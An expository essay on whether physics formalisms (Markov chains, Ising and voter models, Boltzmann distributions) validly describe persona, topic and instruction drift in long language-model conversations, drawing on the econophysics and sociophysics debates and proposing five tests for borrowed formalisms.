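# When physics formalisms validly describe drift in long language-model conversations

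## What drifts in a long conversation, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, and some conversations with them now last hundreds or thousands of turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. Over that many turns, the replies can change in ways nobody requested. Researchers call this drift, meaning a change over turns in some measured property of the replies, such as the character they express, their subject, or how well they follow instructions. Researchers increasingly describe drift with tools from probability and statistical physics, such as Markov chains, diffusion equations and attractors. Whether those tools fit depends on how a model produces a conversation and on what the measurements record.

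### How a model produces a conversation

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program then draws the next token at random from p(w | w₁, …, wₙ), the probability of each token w given the n tokens before it. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

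Two settings control how random the draw is. Temperature divides the scores before softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on a few tokens, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable one. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, used a temperature of 1.0 and a total of 0.9. With settings like these, a model given the same text twice will usually produce two different replies.

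Nothing inside the model changes between turns. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, so to continue a conversation, the software resends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, along with the new one. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next reply. It usually opens with a system prompt, which is a developer's instructions placed before the conversation, and it can contain material the user never sees, such as tool output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context, while older ones drop it. The visible transcript may therefore omit part of the context.

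The context also has a maximum length, called the context window, which is a million tokens for the newest Claude models. What happens near the limit depends on the software. Anthropic's programming interface rejects an input that is too long, whereas chat interfaces can discard the oldest messages first. Another option is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction* defines as automatically summarising older context as the limit approaches. A variant in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* keeps the last few turns word for word and summarises only the older ones, and OpenAI's version carries the earlier state forward in an encrypted item that people cannot read. Anyone who models a conversation as a process has to account for these events, because each one replaces part of the context all at once, at a point determined by the context's length.

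### Persona, topic and instructions

Persona drift is a change in the character a model's replies express. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, a 2026 study of three models, a persona instructed to be cold became warmer and more human-like over 100 turns, and a sarcastic one became milder. Both moved towards the model's own default manner.

Topic drift is a change in subject matter. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured how far people and a model moved from the opening context in spoken conversations. The people moved further than the model in every condition, so some of the drift in a conversation with a person starts with the person. In one condition the conversation moved steadily away from its opening, and in later turns the model's words began to move closer to the user's.

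In one kind of drift, the model stops following its instructions. For example, a system prompt says "Always reply in French", but after several turns the model replies in English. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites recent work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that compliance with instructions falls as conversations get longer across several model architectures. Instruction loss overlaps with persona drift because a persona is often itself an instruction, but a model with no assigned persona can still depart from its usual manner.

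### The measures and what they leave out

None of these properties has a natural unit, so each study has to define a numerical measure. These measures often use an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that a separate model computes for a passage. Embeddings are designed so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two passages with vectors u and v is 1 − u·v/(|u||v|). It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and at most 2, when they point in opposite directions.

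A distance measures how far a conversation has drifted but not in which direction. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset on changes of stylistic tone, labels both whether a turn drifted and in which of two directions. At the fourth turn, about 30% of conversations had moved in each direction. Averaging their distances would merge the two groups into one figure for "drift".

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, combined cosine distance with repeated probe questions, and their protocol shows how a drift score comes about. One model plays a client with an assigned persona and talks to a second model. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the client three questions about stable features of the persona: the values behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. These answers, A₀, are the baseline. Before a later turn t, a separate call gives the same model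 the same persona and the history so far, and repeats the questions. The new answers, Aₜ, never enter the conversation, so the measurement does not disturb it. With E standing for the embedding, the score for each question is

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)).

The probe calls run at temperature zero, which keeps random variation in wording out of the comparison as far as possible.

Luo and Laban state that the score assumes embeddings hardly change when a passage is paraphrased. If so, the score misses any part of a persona that is expressed through phrasing, and if not, it counts harmless rewording as drift. The baseline is also the model's own first answer, so a poor portrayal that stays equally poor scores zero. An answer that picks up relevant details from the conversation scores above zero even if the character is intact.

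The same study found that drift depends on how the conversation history is labelled before the model receives it. Luo and Laban relabelled each model's own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner", without changing the words or their order. For two copies of GPT-4o-mini, this reduced drift on the stress question by 0.042, about three quarters of a standard deviation. A description of the conversation that records only who said what would omit the labelling that caused this reduction.

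Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) average the activations over a reply and project the average onto a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. The whole "persona space" they mapped accounts for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. The projection also does not always track behaviour. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of this axis, and the projection recovered but the behaviour scored by a judge model did not.

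A divergence measures how much two models' probabilities for the next token differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)], summed over the vocabulary, where p comes from the model under test and q from a reference model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It depends on the reference model, whose own behaviour may shift as the context grows, and it does not show whether tone, topic or obedience has changed. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports the average divergence over all turns as an approximation to an equilibrium level. Since a rising curve and a flat one can have the same mean, this average cannot by itself show that the level was steady.

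Judge models are language models that grade replies against a written rubric. They can assess tone and character, which the other measures handle badly, but they also make errors. Luo and Laban used one to detect "echoing", where a model adopts its partner's role. After the relabelling, the judge still flagged echoing in up to 24% of conversations for some pairs of models, but human annotators found none.

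### Drift within eight rounds

Later work on persona drift often cites an early result from Li and colleagues, who called the phenomenon instruction drift. They had two copies of the same model, each with a different system prompt, talk to each other, a method called self-play. Their benchmark has 100 system prompts in five categories: the speaker's character, the language of replies, answer format, facts to remember, and multiple-choice responses. Each prompt comes with a probe question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the program returns the probability that the answer is in French.

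Each conversation ran for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. To test the model at a given round, the researchers took the history up to that point, replaced the partner's latest message with the probe question and scored the answer. LLaMA2-chat-70B's adherence, averaged over 200 conversations, fell gradually across the eight rounds, and a test of GPT-3.5 also showed drift. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

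Li and colleagues suspected that drift comes from the attention mechanism, which weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level within a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They described this as a co-occurrence, and it does not establish that attention causes the drift. The models are also old now, and few real uses resemble two chatbots making small talk under odd instructions. Self-play also has no human partner, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model without one converges on whatever character its training reinforced most.

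### Drift in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions of real work from 29 donors who had used the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. To compare models, they cut one Claude Code session at 12 points. The session had 1,242 turns, or 9,643 steps counting the assistant's tool use. They gave each model the text before a cut and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge scored the answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner, in which a model disclaims personal preferences. They then discarded the answer so that no question affected a later one.

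A long context might alter a model's answers regardless of its content, so as a control the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. It was at least 0.30 on 17 of 23 models from ten organisations. Among the 22 models measured at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15, where the assistant manner was slightly stronger after the real session, to +0.83. Plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap on 21 of the 22 models that received them, so the real session had not simply made the answers worse.

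The timing of the gap fits poorly with the idea of drift as slow movement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 at the first step. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none at step 5 and 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear onset in 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, tested on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real history. In these data the model's manner shifts early and stays shifted, and the order of events seems to matter little. The models also moved away from their default, whereas the cold and sarcastic personas moved towards it.

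The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern across models. Ding and colleagues found an average gap of +0.165 across the 57 sessions with their main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. All five still placed the same two models above the same two others. Newer models also vary widely, with gaps in September 2026 of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

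Compaction, which replaces most of the old text with a summary, made little difference to the gap. Over 169 compaction events, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. Evidently, either the summary keeps enough to sustain the effect or the work that follows quickly restores it. The averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

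A short corrective exchange had a much larger effect, raising the mean score on ten sessions from 1.54 to 2.91. In about 78 tokens, it reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrates a terse answer to a coding request. Similarly structured exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the recovery comes from any orderly interruption. The reminder also nearly dictates the answer that the rubric rewards, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence that anything beyond the answers has changed.

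Another limit, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the 23 models were reading a transcript that another model had written. The comparison shows how a model's manner responds to another model's session, but how each of the 23 would drift in its own session remains untested.

### Paths and ensembles

That limit matters because the physical tools apply to processes that unfold step by step. A stochastic process is a quantity that changes over time partly by chance. Formally, it is a sequence of random variables X₀, X₁, X₂, ..., one for each time step. Here each step is a turn, and X might be a drift score or a topic label. One conversation gives one value of X per turn, and that sequence of values is a path. Rerunning the conversation from the same opening with the same settings produces another path, because the random draws differ. A large collection of such runs is an ensemble.

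Most predictions from statistical physics concern ensembles: how the average moves, how far the paths spread, and how often one crosses a given level. A single transcript can test such predictions only with further assumptions. Li and colleagues averaged over 200 conversations for a similar reason, but they paired the system prompts at random, so the spread in their results mixes differences between instructions with sampling randomness. The average can also be ambiguous, because a mean French score of 0.5 could arise if every reply is half French or if half of the conversations have lost the instruction entirely. These two cases require different dynamical models.

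The coding study has the opposite gap. It has many answers at 12 points along a single path, none of which feeds back into that path. It can show how a language model responds to a given context, but not how the response changes the next context, which a description of the whole process must also include.

A researcher who can choose the measure, the judge and the time step can fit some curve from physics to almost any of these results. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a physical description unless the description also rules out some possible results. For example, a theory of slow accumulation rules out a shift at the first step.

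## What the econophysics and sociophysics debates say about borrowed physics

Physicists have applied the mathematics of gases, magnets and diffusion to human affairs for decades. Econophysics studies markets and economies, and sociophysics studies opinions, languages, crowds and other social behaviour. Critics of both fields, many of them physicists, have long objected that a curve from physics can fit social data without explaining them. We can use their arguments to judge physical descriptions of conversations, although some are weaker and others stronger for a language model than for a market.

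### Four complaints

Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, traces the field to a 1987 conference in Santa Fe that brought physicists and economists together. The best-known critique is *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), by the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, who were sympathetic to the field. They credited physicists with important findings about finance and the structure of industries, where good data are plentiful, but made four complaints.

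The four economists complained that physicists ignored what economists already knew, and compared this to writing a paper on quantum physics without citing any earlier work. Economists had long known, for instance, that most firms are small and a few are enormous. The four also objected to weak statistics. Physicists often identify a power law, p(x) ∝ x^(−a), by plotting data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. A lognormal distribution, which arises when many random factors multiply, traces a parabola on the same axes, and a wide parabola looks straight over the range a typical dataset covers. The economists also said that physicists expected universal regularities in many areas of economic life without good reason. They worried most about the theory, because physicists had borrowed models in which particles exchange energy and the total energy never changes.

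### Money in place of energy

Wealth-exchange models show what is wrong with this borrowing. In a simple version, N people hold M units of money between them. Two people meet at random, pool their money and divide the pool at a random point. If they hold mᵢ and mⱼ beforehand, and ε is a random number between 0 and 1, they afterwards hold

mᵢ′ = ε(mᵢ + mⱼ) and mⱼ′ = (1 − ε)(mᵢ + mⱼ).

The new holdings add up to the old ones, so M stays constant, just as two colliding gas molecules trade energy without changing the total. After many meetings, every division of M among the N people is equally likely. The probability that one person holds m is then proportional to (M − m)^(N−2), the volume of possible ways to divide the rest among the other N − 1 people. As N grows, this approaches

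p(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T), where T = M/N.

This is the Boltzmann distribution, which also describes how molecules in a gas share energy. Here, average money per person replaces temperature.

The derivation is correct, but it depends on the fixed total. Gallegati and colleagues pointed out that industrial economies have no such total, because production creates income, though they allowed that conservation might be a fair approximation for hunter-gatherers. If wealth instead grows, with each person's holding multiplied every year by an independent random factor, the logarithm of each holding follows a random walk and the distribution keeps widening indefinitely. The distribution is then no longer exponential, and T no longer has a fixed value. An exponential might still fit some table of incomes, but that would not justify an explanation that relies on a constraint the economy lacks.

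Conversations have no obvious counterpart to energy either. Scores for persona, topic and obedience can all rise or fall together, so their total is not conserved. The probabilities of a conversation's possible states always sum to one, but this is true of every random process, so it rules nothing out.

### What physicists conceded and what they had achieved

In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, Joseph McCauley, a physicist at the University of Houston, conceded much of this. He agreed that money is not conserved, since credit creates and destroys it, but denied that the main research groups had assumed it was. He also agreed that physicists expected universality without evidence for it. But he rejected the proposed remedy. He thought standard economics texts were worse than no guide at all, and that econometricians forced preconceived models onto data whose statistics keep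 changing. His own group started from histograms of price changes and worked towards a model.

Two of McCauley's technical points apply directly to conversations. Finite data can fit many unrelated models, so a researcher with sparse data can at most rule out some classes of model. He also warned that the distribution of price changes over an interval depends on when the interval starts as well as its length. Similarly, the change between turns 5 and 10 of a conversation may follow a different distribution from the change between turns 105 and 110. A researcher who pools all five-turn changes from one transcript assumes that the distribution stays the same throughout.

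Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who trained as a physicist, thought the four economists had been too gentle. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), he argued that large, clean datasets had protected physicists from the weaknesses of their own methods. Few theoretical physicists study statistical inference. They learn to work with simulations, which they can run for longer if a result is unclear, but economic data can't be extended this way.

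Shalizi's main example was the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two options and those in the minority win. Physicists modelled each player as a set of look-up tables that turn the last few outcomes into a choice. They derived many results from this rule, and some claimed that the results applied to financial markets. Psychologists and economists had meanwhile run experiments on how people choose in competitive situations, and found nothing resembling look-up tables. Anyone who models conversations can make the same mistake by ignoring what engineers already know about the system, such as Luo and Laban's finding that drift depends on how the history is labelled, or the fact that the software replaces old text with a summary.

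The field's best-established result is that price changes have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are far more common than under a normal distribution. Bouchaud shows this for daily changes from 2011 to 2013 in the prices of a set of US stocks, the cost of insuring against default by the same companies, and the volatility implied by their options. After rescaling, the tails of all three follow a power law with an exponent of about 3.5. Under that law, doubling the size of a move reduces its probability density by a factor of about 11, whereas under a normal distribution, going from five to ten standard deviations reduces it by a factor of about 10¹⁶. The shared exponent may not extend to all markets, as McCauley cites exponents from roughly 2 to 7. Physicists also showed that estimates of the correlations between assets from market data are very imprecise, which undermines a standard method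 of choosing investments.

Shalizi observed that these successes depend little on ideas specific to physics and mostly require elementary probability. He gave more credit to the economist John Sutton, who borrowed a way of reasoning from thermodynamics. Thermodynamics sets an upper limit on the efficiency of a heat engine, however it is built. Sutton looked for similar inequalities that hold across a wide class of industry models and checked them against data. Such a bound requires weaker assumptions than a full model, and a single clear violation refutes it.

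A decade after the critique, econophysicists' neglect of economics and weak statistics still made economists reluctant to accept their work. In his own account of thirty years of econophysics, Bouchaud wrote that the field had produced many papers, perhaps few of them very good and certainly too many of them very bad, and had very little influence on mainstream economics.

### Universality and the social atom

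Sociophysicists had less data than econophysicists to test their models against. In their survey *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) admitted that theoretical models far outnumbered measurements. Physicists had justified many of the models by "vague plausibility arguments" and had paid little attention to testing them. Vazquez (2022) made the same complaint in *Modeling and analysis of social phenomena*, adding that the standard models of opinion had given very limited new insight into real life.

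Castellano and colleagues defended simple models by appealing to universality. Their example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each spin is +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, while heat flips them at random. Most spins align only below a critical temperature. Near that temperature, very different materials behave the same way, because only general features such as symmetry and the number of dimensions matter. If societies work similarly, a crude model of individuals could still give the right large-scale pattern.

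In a commentary on econophysics, Shalizi objects to this kind of argument because universality holds near critical points and nobody had proved a corresponding result for models of human choice. Fortunato, Macy and Redner (2013), in *Editorial*, were more hopeful but required a sufficiently large number of constituents. That condition is a serious obstacle for conversations, which have two participants. Rerunning a conversation ten thousand times does not make it a large system, because the runs never influence one another. The thousands of tokens in a context do interact when the model computes its reply, but anyone claiming universality would have to show that a drift score depends on those tokens as a magnet's total magnetisation depends on its spins.

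Pablo Jensen, also a physicist, accepts that simple models can correct intuitions but doubts that they teach much about real societies. *The politics of physicists' social models* (Jensen, 2019) illustrates both points with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In Jensen's version, agents move between city blocks and are happiest in a block that is exactly half full. With 40% of all places occupied, everyone could be perfectly satisfied. Yet when agents move whenever it makes them happier, some blocks empty and the rest become about 71% full, and average satisfaction is 0.586 out of 1. The model shows that a collective pattern need not reflect what individuals want, but it does not explain why any actual city is segregated. Even within the model, a vanishingly small share of altruists can overturn the result.

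Better data do not always show which explanation is right. Jensen discusses a model that explains the number of employment centres in some 9,000 US cities by traffic congestion alone. The model fits well, but firms also cluster to share customers and information, and a model based on those motives might fit the same noisy data. Drift is similarly hard to explain, because a falling compliance curve could result from fading attention to the system prompt, imitation of the conversation partner or a pull towards the model's default manner.

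Jensen's deeper objection is that people are not "social atoms". An atom keeps its identity through a chemical reaction because changing its nucleus takes far more energy than the reaction supplies. Human characteristics are not protected in this way, and other people continually reshape them. Language models fall between atoms and people. They resemble atoms in that their parameters stay fixed throughout a conversation, so the same context gives the same probabilities for the next token. But warmth and stubbornness are properties of a model and its context together, and the context changes at every turn. A formalism that gives the model a fixed warmth and lets the conversation act on it therefore wrongly treats warmth as if it were as stable as the parameters.

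### Tests against elections and surveys

Fortunato and colleagues (2013) pointed to the new abundance of data and wrote that "Sociophysics models cannot avoid validation any more". In the same year, the physicists Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues tested the voter model, in which each person repeatedly copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (2013) compared the model with US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. Census records of where people live and commute determined who could copy whom, and copying was imperfect. The researchers adjusted the amount of error until the spread of vote shares across counties matched the observed standard deviation of about 0.11.

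In the adjusted model, the correlation between counties' vote shares fell with the logarithm of the distance between them, as it does in the real results, though the researchers had not used this pattern to adjust the model. This supports the model only to a limited extent, because the simulation began from the actual results of 2000, which already had the pattern, so the model only had to preserve it. It could still have failed, since too little copying error strengthened the correlations over time and too much destroyed them.

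The researchers then used the 2000 results to predict how far each county would deviate from the national average in 2004. They did not intend the model to predict the winner. For 80% of counties, the predicted deviation was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real one. But counties keep their political leanings for a long time, so a forecast that every county would repeat its 2000 deviation might also do well. The ratios alone do not show how much the copying mechanism adds to the forecast's accuracy.

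Later work gave a stronger reason to include social influence and also revealed a flaw in the mathematics. In *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution*, Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2018) separated each county's long-run average from its fluctuations around that average in ten elections. The fluctuations of neighbouring counties had a correlation of 83%, higher than that of their averages. Similar local cultures could explain similar averages but not counties moving together, although regional news or economic shocks might explain the shared movement. The flaw was that the original model's noise had the same strength at every vote share. *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options* (2018) shows that this can produce impossible results, such as negative numbers of voters, when a party's share is near 0 or 1. In Mori and colleagues' version, the noise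 shrinks to zero at both ends. Many drift measures are also bounded, such as a compliance score between 0 and 1, and constant noise would cause the same problem for them.

Empirical work has grown since then, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) devotes a whole part to it. The most demanding of these tests went badly for the models. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, took four models of opinion change, one of them derived from experiments, and fitted each to early waves of the European Social Survey. They then asked each model to predict later waves from the ones before. As a null model they used the forecast that nothing changes, and they scored each model M by

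V = 1 − E(M)/E(M₀),

where E(M) is the model's total prediction error and E(M₀) that of the null model. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than "no change" scores 0.

On artificial data generated by the models themselves, the procedure generally worked when opinions moved enough. But on six survey questions whose answers had shifted substantially, scores were close to zero. The fitting program had repeatedly set parameters that stopped the simulated people from influencing one another, because each model fit best when it imitated the null.

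The score compares each prediction with a single observed outcome, so a very random model can score below zero even on data generated by its own equations. This happened in 72% of runs with one of the four models. A sampled conversation is also random, so a correct model of it may predict any single transcript badly. A fairer test would compare the predicted distribution with the distribution of outcomes over many reruns of the conversation.

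### Update rules measured in language models

In most opinion models, the researcher invents the rule by which individuals change their minds. Experiments with people suggest that such rules can be rough. In one that Vazquez cites, participants who saw another person's answer to a question kept their own in 60% of cases, moved towards the other answer in 30% and adopted it in 10%. With language models, researchers can measure the rule in as much detail as they like before asking which physical model it matches.

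De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, did this for ten models that are now old. Each of N simulated agents held one of two arbitrary labels. At each step a program picked one agent, sent the language model a list of everyone else's labels and took the reply as that agent's new label. Let m be the number of agents with the first label minus the number with the second, divided by N. The researchers measured P(m), the probability that the reply was the first label, and found that in groups of 50 it approximately followed

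P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority.

This is exactly the rule for flipping a spin in the Curie–Weiss model, a version of the Ising model in which every spin interacts with every other. Its consequences follow from a short calculation. The average new label is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm), so on average m changes at the rate

dm/dt = −m + tanh(βm).

For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small majority shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. Complete agreement requires a larger β, because even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite label with a probability of about e^(−2β). Dissent therefore stays rare in a group of N only if Ne^(−2β) is below about 1. The threshold is near β = ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

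The measured β generally fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues used the point where it crossed the threshold to estimate the largest group that could readily agree: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Full simulations supported these estimates. The time to agreement rose steeply near the estimated limit for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o and grew slowly for GPT-4 Turbo, although the researchers ran the 1,000-agent case only once.

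The agreement with physics is partly due to the experiment's design. The agents had no memory, so the next label depended only on the current list and the Markov property held by construction. The researchers also randomly swapped the two label names to cancel the models' preference for one of them. This guarantees that P(−m) = 1 − P(m), so the curve's symmetry is a result of the design. The design did not otherwise fix the curve's shape, which sometimes differed from the theory. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow the tanh rule, and with the labels "yes" and "no", the bias towards "yes" was too strong for the swapping to cancel. Neither simplification applies to an ordinary conversation, which keeps its history and uses meaningful words.

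A measured rule can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, gave newer models an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, showed them one neighbour's opinion and varied it. The slope of the reply against the neighbour's opinion gives a coupling γ, which ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Yang put such couplings into a classical model of opinion change, the Friedkin–Johnsen equation

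x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ)x(0),

where x lists everyone's opinions and W contains the weights that each agent gives to the others. A higher γ should bring a group closer to consensus.

In discussions among six agents writing free text, the opposite happened. The groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the lowest couplings, nearly agreed, while DeepSeek's group stayed far apart. Yang then measured the pull that a whole group's written arguments exert on one agent. This measure correctly predicted which of the five models' groups would converge, and its correlation with the final spread of opinions across sixteen models was −0.70. The equation may be wrong as well as the coefficient. If influences simply added up, agents that respond more to one neighbour should also respond more to a group. Across 15 language models the association was negative, though the evidence is only suggestive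 (p = 0.07).

Yang also tested whether agents who agree have influenced one another, by starting groups from different average opinions about facts such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water. Groups running on Qwen ended at the same value wherever they began, whereas groups running on DeepSeek kept their starting average. Either result could look like consensus in a single run, but the Qwen agents had converged on an answer the model already favoured.

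Some regularities in simulated societies do not depend on behaviour. Okun's law is the observation that output falls when unemployment rises, and researchers have cited its appearance in EconAgent, a simulated economy of language-model households, as a sign of realism. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced the language model with a policy that contains no behaviour, and the law still appeared because it was an accounting identity built into the simulated economy. The Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation, did depend on the households' decisions. Itkin recommends running such a substitution before using any regularity as evidence.

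Researchers continue to bring physicists' models into this area. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts the Ising model, and the Potts model that extends it to more than two states, to debates between language models. The same equations are harder to justify for a long conversation between one person and one model, which lacks the many interacting agents found in these debates.

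### What carries over to conversations

Fortunato and colleagues observed that history happens only once, so social scientists can't see what else could have happened. Researchers can restart a conversation between models from an identical context thousands of times. They can also change one message and keep everything else fixed, which lets them test causes experimentally. Shalizi contrasted real data with simulations, which a researcher can run for longer if the result is unclear. Conversations between models are like simulations in this respect, so scarce data is rarely a good excuse for an unclear result.

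Exact reruns, however, require a second model or a fixed script, because nobody can return a human partner to the same state of mind. Even ten thousand reruns of one opening don't sample any others. More runs reduce random error but don't correct a bad measure. With enough runs, a statistical test will reject almost any simple equation, so it is more useful to compare the size of the equation's errors with those of a simpler account.

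The other complaints apply to conversations almost unchanged, and together with the later attempts at validation they suggest five tests for a borrowed formalism.

1. The variable has a definition that does not depend on the formalism. A persona score from a fixed rubric passes. An "energy" defined as E = −log p, where p is the observed frequency of a state, fails if it serves as evidence for a Boltzmann distribution, since p = e^(−E) then holds for any frequencies whatever.

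2. The formalism's assumptions hold on the data it describes. Wealth-exchange models failed here because they needed a fixed total. Yang's pairwise coupling failed because it came from a different kind of interaction. A regression that finds a restoring force in a drift score needs similar checks on its noise and its time step.

3. The formalism predicts better than a null model. "No change" is the obvious null for slow drift. For Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, where the model's manner shifted early and then barely moved, a single early jump followed by a constant level is a harder one to beat.

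4. The formalism predicts something that played no part in fitting it. This could be the later turns of a conversation, the behaviour from a new opening or the effect of inserting a particular message. De Marzo and colleagues' agreement times are an example, because the estimate of β came from single replies.

5. The result could have been false. Okun's law in EconAgent fails this test, and so does any fluctuation theorem that follows from the definition of entropy production alone. A model with enough free parameters fails it too, as McCauley said of a theory that treats market crashes as critical points.

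### Identity, fitted model or analogy

Bouchaud divides econophysics models into phenomenological ones, which summarise an observation, metaphorical ones, which illustrate a mechanism, and realistic ones, which build a system from its parts. A different division is more useful for conversations, because some of the physics holds by definition.

A mathematical identity holds whatever happens in the conversation. Softmax gives each token a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the token's score and τ is the temperature setting. For every model, this is exactly a Boltzmann distribution with energy −s, which is why engineers use the word "temperature". But the identity doesn't restrict how a persona changes over a hundred turns. Identities are still useful because they allow exact calculations and reveal programming errors when they appear to fail.

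A fitted model has parameters estimated from data, and data can show that it is wrong. Confidence in it should depend on the tests it passes, and it may hold only for one language model, one measure or one range of turns. An analogy borrows vocabulary or a picture without establishing the conditions that gave the words their meaning. Researchers can use it to think of experiments, but not to predict the results.

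De Marzo and colleagues' study contains all three. The step from the tanh rule to the critical value β = 1 is mathematics, and it holds in the limit of large groups for any agents that obey the rule. The claim that a particular language model obeys the rule, with a particular β, is a fitted model, and it failed for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also compared their critical group sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, and suggested that intelligence sets the limit in both cases. This is an analogy, because maintaining a relationship has little in common with reading a list of labels and replying with one of them.

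## When a conversation can be treated as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present state. A conversation is a Markov chain by construction if the state includes everything the model reads, but that description is far too large to use. Using a topic label or a persona score as the state makes the chain small enough to estimate from data. The Markov assumption is then usually false, so the chain's practical value depends on how large the resulting errors are.

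### States and transition probabilities

Let Xₙ be the state of a conversation after turn n. The process has the Markov property if, for all states i and j and every possible history,

P(Xₙ₊₁ = j | Xₙ = i, Xₙ₋₁, …, X₀) = P(Xₙ₊₁ = j | Xₙ = i).

Once the present state is known, learning how the conversation reached it then doesn't help predict the next state. The process is time-homogeneous if the probability on the right is also the same at every turn. A single table, the transition matrix P, then describes the whole process. Its entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one turn, so each row sums to one.

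Suppose a model's replies are either formal or casual. After a formal reply, the next is formal with probability 0.9, and after a casual reply, the next is formal with probability 0.3. The rows of the transition matrix P are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities over two turns. For example, if one reply is formal, the reply two turns later is formal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. In general, Pᵏ gives the probabilities over k turns. The method is attractive because measurements of single turns yield predictions for a hundred turns ahead.

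A process can have the Markov property without being time-homogeneous. If casual replies become more likely as the context grows, each turn has its own transition matrix. Adding the turn number to the state restores homogeneity, but each conversation then visits each state at most once, so researchers need many conversations to estimate every turn's matrix.

### The whole window as the state

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that any language model with a fixed context window is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. The state is all the text in the window, and a step is one token instead of one turn. While the text is shorter than the window, each step adds one token, with the probability that the model gives that token. Once the window is full, each step also drops the oldest token. Every other transition has probability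 zero. The Markov property holds because the model's probabilities depend only on the text in the window, and the chain is time-homogeneous because the model's parameters never change.

With T tokens in the vocabulary and room for K tokens in the window, there are T + T² + … + Tᴷ states. Zekri and colleagues wrote out the full matrix for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 states. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10^4,814 states (1,024 × log₁₀(50,257) ≈ 4,814). A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a million-token window would have about 10^5,000,000.

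Nobody can estimate such a matrix by counting transitions, because the number of samples required grows roughly as Tᴷ. An ordinary conversation also never visits the same state twice, since every step lengthens the text until the window is full. The language model can compute any single row of the matrix, but this only restates what the model does without simplifying it.

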